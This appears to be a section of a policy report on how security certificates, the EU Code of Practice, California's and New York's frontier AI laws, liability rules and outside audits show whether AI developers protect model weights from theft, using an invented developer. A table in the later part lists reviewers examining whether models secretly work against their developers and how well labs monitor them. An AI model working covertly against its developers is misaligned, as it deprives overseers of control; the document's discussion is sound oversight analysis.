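The Code is voluntary, and following it is not "conclusive evidence of compliance" with the Act, according to the text that Zacherl (2025) reproduces in *Code of Practice*. But the Code is much more specific about model weights than either ISO standard. A developer that signs it must set a Security Goal, which specifies the attackers its defences are meant to stop. These must include insiders and outside attackers who do not work for a state. The glossary describes an outside attacker with several months, up to €1 million and major existing infrastructure for cyberattacks, which resembles the crime syndicates in RAND's SL3. The Code explicitly requires a developer to plan for state attackers only if the developer expects them.

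| Subject | What signatories of the Code commit to | Closest provision in ISO/IEC 27001 |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | Naming those the defences should stop | A risk assessment, with no required attacker |
| Copies of the weights | A registry of every device and location that stores them | An inventory of information, with owners |
| Copying | Alerts if someone copies weights to a device the company does not manage | Measures against data leakage |
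| Encryption | At least 256-bit security, with the keys in a dedicated security chip | Rules on cryptography, which the company writes |
| Access | Checks at least every six months on which people and software have access | Reviews under the company's own policy |
| Simulated attacks | Frequent ones, "as appropriate" to the risk | No requirement for a penetration test |

The registry would have to include the backup that a former employee left at Alder, the imaginary developer that certified only its customer service. The backup was outside the certificate's scope, but the Code covers copies in all locations.

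Signatories can still replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, and phase measures in as their models become more capable. A model is exempt from the security commitment if it is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download.

The Code requires less outside review than certification does. It calls for regular independent security reviews only "if internal expertise is inadequate", and the developer makes that judgement, at least initially. A certification body returns every year regardless of the developer's expertise. But reviews under the Code are meant to establish whether the defences are effective against the attackers in the Security Goal, and an ordinary ISO audit, with little direct testing, would be weak evidence of that.

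A certificate can support the report that a signatory must send the EU's AI Office before releasing a model. The report must explain how the signatory's defences meet its Security Goal, including how far they align with relevant international standards or other guidance, and the Code gives RAND's study as an example. In the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, signatories also recognise that they "may be able to rely on international standards" as far as these cover the Code's provisions. Alder could cite its ISO/IEC 27001 certificate when describing how it controls access, but it would still have to explain how its 500-gigabyte alert would stop an insider who copied a little less each day.

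The AI Office receives this report with only the redactions that national security law requires, while the public receives a summary at most. An official at the AI Office could therefore know far more about how a developer protects its model weights than anyone could learn from its certificate.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both require large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. A large frontier developer has annual revenues above $500 million and has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The framework must cover the company's "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights" against unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders, according to the text of SB 53 in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The New York State Senate's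 *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same words. "Unreleased" seems to refer to the weights rather than the models, so the requirement probably includes models that customers already use but cannot download.

New York's governor signed the current version of the RAISE Act in March 2026, after negotiating amendments that brought it closer to California's law. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

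| | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Framework must describe | How the developer "approaches" weight security | "In detail" how the developer "handles" it |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after establishing or reasonably believing that one has occurred |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
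| Minimum strength of weight security | None | None |
| Does a certificate count as compliance? | No | No |

Both laws require the framework to describe how the developer incorporates international standards. A developer could cite ISO/IEC 27001 in that description, whether or not it holds a certificate. The only substitutes either law accepts are federal rules designated by the state, and these can replace only the duty to report incidents.

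Neither law requires developers to report every theft of weights. Accessing or copying weights without authorisation counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. If someone copied Alder's best model but had not yet harmed anyone with it, Alder would probably not have to report the theft under these provisions.

Both laws get their main legal force from requiring developers to follow their own frameworks. If Alder promised that two people would approve every export of weights and then let engineers export them alone, New York could seek a penalty, but only if it found out. In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), the advocacy group ARI objects that California has no systematic way to verify compliance and must rely on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Developers can also redact details from the published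 framework to protect their security, though they must explain the redactions as far as they safely can and keep the full text for five years.

ISO auditors could help with this problem, because they also check whether a company follows its own rules. If Alder made the promises in its framework part of its ISMS, with the research cluster in scope, the auditors could ask for the export records and see whether two people had signed each one. Their report would be useful evidence that Alder was following its framework. The certificate would be much less useful, since it would not show that the auditors had looked at exports.

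Keeping a certificate could become part of the legal duty. If Alder's framework promised to maintain ISO/IEC 27001 certification for the systems that hold its weights, losing the certificate could put Alder in breach. Holding the certificate would prove only that Alder had kept that promise, not that the weights were secure.

Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, again based on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

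### Reasonable care after a breach

Some American states reward companies for following a recognised security framework. The Ohio Revised Code's *Businesses Maintaining Recognized Cybersecurity Programs* lists the ISO/IEC 27000 family, which includes ISO/IEC 27001, among these frameworks. A company that follows a listed framework has an affirmative defence if it is sued over a data breach, meaning it can defeat the claim by proving that it met the law's conditions, even if its security failed.

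Under Ohio's law, the company must have and follow a written security programme that "reasonably conforms" to the current version of the framework, but it does not need a certificate. When a new edition comes out, the company has a year to conform to it. The programme must also suit the company's size, activities and resources, the sensitivity of its information, and the cost of better tools.

A certificate would help to prove conformity but would not be enough on its own. If hackers stole customer records from Alder's certified service, Alder could show the court its certificate, but the customers' lawyers could reply that Alder had skipped its own access reviews for the past eight months. If they were right, Alder might lose the defence despite its valid certificate.

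The defence would not help Alder if the hackers had taken only model weights. It covers only tort claims (claims for harm rather than for breaking a contract) about personal information or other information that can identify an individual, and model weights are not normally either of these.

Somebody harmed by a stolen model would probably have to rely on ordinary negligence law, because New York's RAISE Act does not let private individuals sue under it. If criminals used Alder's stolen model to attack a hospital and the hospital sued Alder, it would first have to persuade the court that Alder owed it a duty of care, which is far from certain. Alder could then offer its certificate as evidence that it had taken reasonable precautions.

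The court could accept that Alder had followed a respected standard and still decide that this was not enough. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a US appeals court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather reports. Tugs did not yet generally carry radios, but the court held that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. The hospital's lawyers could likewise argue that AI developers have been too slow to adopt hardware limits on outgoing data.

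They could also ask for the records behind the certificate, which might show that Alder's head of infrastructure knew about a weakness and formally accepted the risk. That record would help Alder if the reasons were good, but it might be the hospital's best evidence if the only reason was that a stronger defence would have slowed down research.

California has created a voluntary audit with a similar legal role. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on AI auditing in September 2026, CIO Dive reported. SB 813 creates a class of state-credentialed auditors, and the criteria for them are due by May 2027. If someone later sues a company over harm from its AI, such an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" liability (Moses, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, 2026). AB 1405 creates a compulsory register of AI auditors from 2029. Neither law requires a developer to have an audit.

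### Certificates in contracts

A certificate has its clearest effect when a buyer makes it a condition of sale. If a hospital's contract requires its supplier to hold an accredited ISO/IEC 27001 certificate, a valid certificate with the right scope satisfies that term. The hospital can reject a bidder without one and doesn't have to show that the bidder's security is weak. The British government already requires Cyber Essentials certification for some public contracts.

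Requiring suppliers to be certified mainly saves the buyer work. A hospital with 300 suppliers cannot examine each one's access controls, so it relies on the certification bodies. The contract can also fill some of the gaps in a public certificate, for instance by requiring the supplier to disclose its Statement of Applicability and report any suspension of the certificate or reduction in its scope.

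Like most customers, the hospital cares more about its own data than about theft of model weights, so its contract would probably leave out the research cluster. Alder could then meet every term without protecting its next model.

Governments have broader interests than most buyers and could use their purchasing power to protect people who are not party to the contract. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments require frontier AI audits when they buy AI systems, with especially strong requirements for uses such as health and defence. These audits would cover more than the product, so a government could learn something about the security of the model's weights.

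### OpenAI's voluntary report

Developers also mention the ISO standards in voluntary reports to international bodies. The G7's Hiroshima AI Process has a reporting framework, run by the OECD, in which developers answer a common set of questions, including one on how they protect unreleased model weights.

OpenAI wrote in its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) that its security practices were "aligned with" ISO 27001 and three other frameworks. It described unreleased weights as core intellectual property and said it gave access only to people whose roles required it. It also listed encryption, real-time monitoring, physical security at data centres and a dedicated team for insider threats. The report does not state how many people have access, give any limit on outgoing data or name any attacker.

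OpenAI also said that an independent auditor reviewed its security measures at least once a year. Such reviews are relevant to the security of model weights, but the company did not say whether the auditor examined the systems that hold unreleased models. OpenAI was more specific about the ISO audit in an answer about incidents, where it said that it used its incident records as evidence for ISO 27001 and SOC 2. ISO/IEC 42001 was still "under review for future alignment" in April 2025, well before the company displayed a badge for it.

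OpenAI's report is the company's own account of its precautions. It may be evidence of reasonable care, but it does not prove that the company met any security duty. Such reports may now carry more legal risk for the companies that write them. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has prohibited frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. California might therefore be able to penalise a developer that falsely claimed in a voluntary report that its certificate covered its unreleased weights.

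## What would make a certificate say more about model weights?

A developer could make its certificate much more informative about how it protects model weights from theft without waiting for a new ISO standard. The easiest change is to rewrite the scope statement, which is only a sentence or two long, and the hardest is to let outside experts examine the whole company for years.

### Naming the weights in the scope

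Published scopes mostly list products, which leaves open whether the audit covered training systems or unreleased models. Alder, the imaginary developer that certified only its customer service, might have a scope like this:

> *Invented example:* The information security management system supporting the Alder API and Alder Assistant services.

Alder could extend its ISMS to its models' weights and write this instead:

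> *Invented example:* This certificate covers the information security management system that protects all copies of the weights of models that Alder trains, including checkpoints, backups and the weights of unreleased models. The scope includes the clusters where Alder trains and runs these models and the systems that store and transfer their weights, whether Alder owns or rents the machines. It also includes everyone with access to the weights. It excludes weights that Alder has published and copies that customers keep in their own data centres.

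A reader would learn from the second statement that Alder has to assess the risk of theft for the model it is training now, and that its auditors can ask about it. "All copies" is the most demanding phrase because it covers the backup that a former employee made, even if Alder has forgotten it. An auditor who found that backup could ask why it was missing from the inventory, and Alder could not reply that it was out of scope.

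Naming checkpoints explicitly would make a certificate more informative. The Foundation for American Innovation found that existing standards do not define weights, checkpoints or training runs as critical assets, so a developer that wrote only "model weights" might mean just the finished model.

This wording would reveal very little, because everyone knows that AI developers have training clusters and unreleased models. Alder could leave out street addresses and project code names.

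Alder's management and its certification body would both have to agree to the new scope, and the certification body would need auditors who understand training clusters. Going by the 2007 table, adding 400 researchers to the 150 people already in scope would lengthen the initial audit from 13 days to less than 19.5. Preparing for the audit would add more work than the extra audit days, since Alder would first have to find all its checkpoints.

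The certificate would be informative partly because of that difficulty. An ordinary certificate does little to distinguish strong developers from weak ones, because nearly all of them have one. Suppose that 40% of developers with strong security and 10% of those with weak security held a certificate with the wider scope. A reader who saw one could then raise their estimate of the chance that the developer is strong from 30% to 63%, compared with 32% for the ordinary certificate in the earlier example. But the reader would still not know which attackers Alder could stop.

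### Describing the assumed attacker

Alder could publish its Statement of Applicability (SoA), which would show which controls it applies but not how strict they are. For judging weight theft, a short summary of the attacker it planned for would be more useful:

> *Invented example:* We design our protection of model weights to stop criminal groups and employees acting alone. We do not expect it to stop a state intelligence service. Our chief executive has accepted that risk until June 2027.

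If Alder and Birch both published a summary like this, readers could see that Birch's higher risk score reflected a more capable attacker rather than weaker security. Anthropic already publishes a similar statement in its risk reports. Alder could also put the summary in its security policy, which the auditors read, so they could compare it with the risk assessment.

A state would learn from the summary that Alder does not expect to stop it, but a capable intelligence service could probably work that out without the summary. If Alder also published its SoA, it should leave out any controls it has not yet implemented.

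Only Alder would have to agree, though its lawyers might object. Someone harmed by a stolen model could cite in court the risk Alder had accepted, and California could penalise a false claim about stopping criminals. These legal risks give readers reason to take the statement more seriously than a slogan about "industry-leading security".

### Citing a set of controls for weights

An ISO/IEC 27001 certificate can refer to controls from sources other than Annex A. According to Watkins, the 2024 edition of ISO/IEC 27006-1 explains how (in clause 8.2.3, according to IAF), and the certificate must not imply that it certifies conformity to the other source. A company could therefore adopt an outside list of controls, include them in its Statement of Applicability and have the auditors check them along with the rest. The certificate could mention the list but would still certify only the company's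 information security management system.

OpenAI has done this with ISO/IEC 27017, which covers cloud services, and ISO/IEC 27018, which covers personal data in public clouds. When it announced its ISO/IEC 27001 certificate, OpenAI wrote that its "control implementation also conforms to additional control sets" from these two standards. The introduction to the same portal describes OpenAI's products more loosely as "ISO 27001, 27017, 27018, and 27701 certified". A customer who read only the introduction might think OpenAI held a separate certificate for each standard, or that an auditor had certified ChatGPT itself.

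A set of controls for weights could follow the same route, with the same danger. If a certificate cited controls based on RAND's SL3, the developer's sales team might call the company "SL3 certified".

Somebody would first have to write the set of controls. The Foundation for American Innovation recommends starting with a proven list, such as the controls for high-impact systems from NIST, the American standards agency, and documenting what training clusters need beyond it. NIST and the Cloud Security Alliance are already adapting their controls for AI in this way. The draft SL5 standard is another possible source, but most developers are probably far below that level, so a set for SL3 would be useful sooner.

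The set of controls would need numerical requirements to improve on Annex A. If one control required that stealing a complete model over the network take at least 100 days, Alder would have to limit outgoing data to 50 gigabytes a day for its five-terabyte model. That is a tenth of the amount that currently triggers its alert. An auditor who found a higher limit could then record a nonconformity, which Annex A gives no grounds for.

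Publishing such a limit would be fairly safe if hardware enforced it, because a thief who knew the limit would still have to wait 100 days. An alarm threshold should stay secret, because a thief who knew it could stay just below it.

This option needs wider agreement than the first two, because developers would have to adopt the set and certification bodies would have to be competent to audit it. Certification bodies might also insist on a formally published standard, because IAF says the clause is about references to "other standards".

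### Reporting the result of an attack exercise

All the options so far rely on auditors who mostly read records and check settings. A developer could also hire an independent team to try to steal its weights, and publish the result next to its certificate:

> *Invented example:* Between March and May 2027, an outside team spent ten weeks trying to get a five-terabyte decoy file out of our training cluster, starting with an ordinary researcher's account. Our security staff did not know the dates. The team got 3% of the file out before we stopped them. We did not allow bribery or physical break-ins.

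This statement would give a reader direct evidence about a specific kind of attacker, which no ISO certificate does. The test's conditions matter as much as its result, because physical access and human intelligence account for 12 of the 38 routes on RAND's list, and this test would have covered few, if any, of them.

A developer could mislead readers by publishing only its best results. Suppose Alder commissions five independent tests without fixing anything in between, and each outside team has a 70% chance of succeeding. The chance that at least one team fails is about 83%, so Alder would probably have a good result to publish. Alder could avoid this by announcing each test in advance and committing to report the outcome.

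The decoy would keep the real weights out of the testers' hands, and Alder could withhold the method until it had fixed the weaknesses. Alder, the testers and any cloud provider whose machines were involved would have to agree on the terms. A realistic test against state-level attackers would probably need a government's help. The certification body could take part, as South Korea plans for its own scheme, but it would not have to.

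### Deeper outside review

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for frontier AI audits, which would cover weight theft. The costs and dates in the table are the paper's rough estimates from January 2026.

| Level | Duration and cost | What auditors can examine | What they could find out about weight security | Feasible from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | One system through an API, plus some internal documents | Glaring gaps; they mostly rely on the company's word | Already |
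| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Internal documents, logs and staff in several departments | Basic failures, and gaps between policy and practice in the areas sampled | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Any system, process or decision | Whether all important security measures work as described | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records and sites, with unannounced inspections by several teams | Deliberate attempts to deceive the auditors | Possibly late 2027 |

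An AAL describes how confident the auditor is in the conclusion, while RAND's security levels (SLs) describe how strong the defences are. An AAL-3 audit could therefore conclude with high confidence that a developer's security was very poor. A reader worried about weight theft would ideally want both, such as a finding at AAL-2 that a developer had reached SL3.

An AAL-2 audit would disclose more than any of the earlier options, though mainly to the auditors, who could publish a shortened report. It would need the developer's consent unless a law or a major customer required it. Staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce helped write the paper. These organisations now carry out outside reviews and could benefit from more demand for them.

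Anthropic and OpenAI began giving outside evaluators deeper access in autumn 2026. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, has what Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) calls "employee-like access". Six of its staff work in Anthropic's offices on the company's equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four "embedded assessors" in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

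The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September, also provides for outside auditors. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire them by 31 December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). The commitments are voluntary, and there is no deadline for finishing the audits.

None of these reviews has weight security as its stated focus:

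| Reviewer | Stated focus | Does it cover weight theft? |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risk assessments, including a November report on how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research | Not the subject of that report; otherwise unclear |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models secretly work against their developers' intentions | Not listed |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Analysing models' internal workings during training | Not listed |
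| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in one large training run, and how well OpenAI monitors its models | Not listed |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behaviour | Not listed |
| Auditors under the White House accord | Whether each company's controls on its models are working | Not listed; it may depend on which controls the company adopts |

The stated focuses at OpenAI come mainly from the company's announcement, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo Research, in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and Transluce, in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, describe their own parts in similar terms.

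The accord treats cybersecurity as a risk from the models themselves. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, summarises the first requirement as monitoring what models can do and making sure they don't hack into other systems. A model could meet that requirement and still be easy to steal. Stan reports that the companies have until 31 January 2027 to put minimum internal standards in place for their safety controls. If a company included the protection of weights in those standards, its auditor could check whether the company met them.

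The terms of the current reviews also suggest how much the public would learn from a review of weight security. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, although METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that the redactions mattered. Transluce is not allowed to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If the same rule applied to a security review, the public would learn nothing about the models a thief might want most, though a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board would receive the full findings.

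### Cost, expertise, leaks and false confidence

Cost is the weakest objection for the largest developers. A $1 million AAL-2 audit would add about 1.3% to the reported $78 million cost of training GPT-4, and newer models may well cost more to train. A small company could struggle to pay for the audit but could still rewrite its scope statement.

A shortage of experts is a more serious problem. METR is working with both Anthropic and OpenAI, which suggests that few organisations can do this kind of work. Those that can mostly specialise in how models behave, whereas a review of weight security needs people who know how to break into a training cluster. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a lead auditor could hire specialist subcontractors, but security firms with this experience are probably scarce too.

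In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) doubts that anyone is ready to "audit" AI companies, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might escape human control. Weight security seems better suited to auditing, because experts can count copies of the weights, measure how fast data can leave a building and try to steal a decoy. Cotra also warns against relying on experts' opaque judgement. That warning applies to weight security too, since auditors can't publish all their evidence without helping thieves. They can at least publish what they tested and under what conditions.

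Every outside reviewer is another possible source of leaks. An auditor with notes on the weak points of several developers would be an attractive target. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents of its own. In March, attackers stole a key for using public AI models and ran up charges. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data. METR believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information, but it considered both incidents near misses.

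Developers can reduce this risk by keeping the evidence on their own premises. OpenAI screens Transluce's staff, who will work at its offices on devices it provides. Auditors reviewing weight security would not need a copy of the weights. But strict controls can make a review less useful. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, criticises OpenAI for restricting which employees the assessors can talk to and for giving them no access to its internal messages. Von Arx says that employees help reviewers find their blind spots. In a security review, auditors might learn about a forgotten checkpoint only through a casual conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

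More detail could also create false confidence, because a reader who sees "model weights" on a certificate may assume that the weights are safe. The wider scope statement is the most open to this misreading, so it would work best with a description of which attackers the developer planned for and which might still succeed. Readers can already draw the same wrong conclusion from a certificate that covers only a chatbot, and a more specific statement would at least give them a claim they could question.

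People can also remain confident in an audit finding after the facts behind it have changed. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to state their assumptions and lapse automatically when those assumptions stop being true. Under this rule, if Alder moved its weights to a new data centre, a finding about the old one would lapse that day, but its ISO certificate could remain valid until the next surveillance audit or longer.
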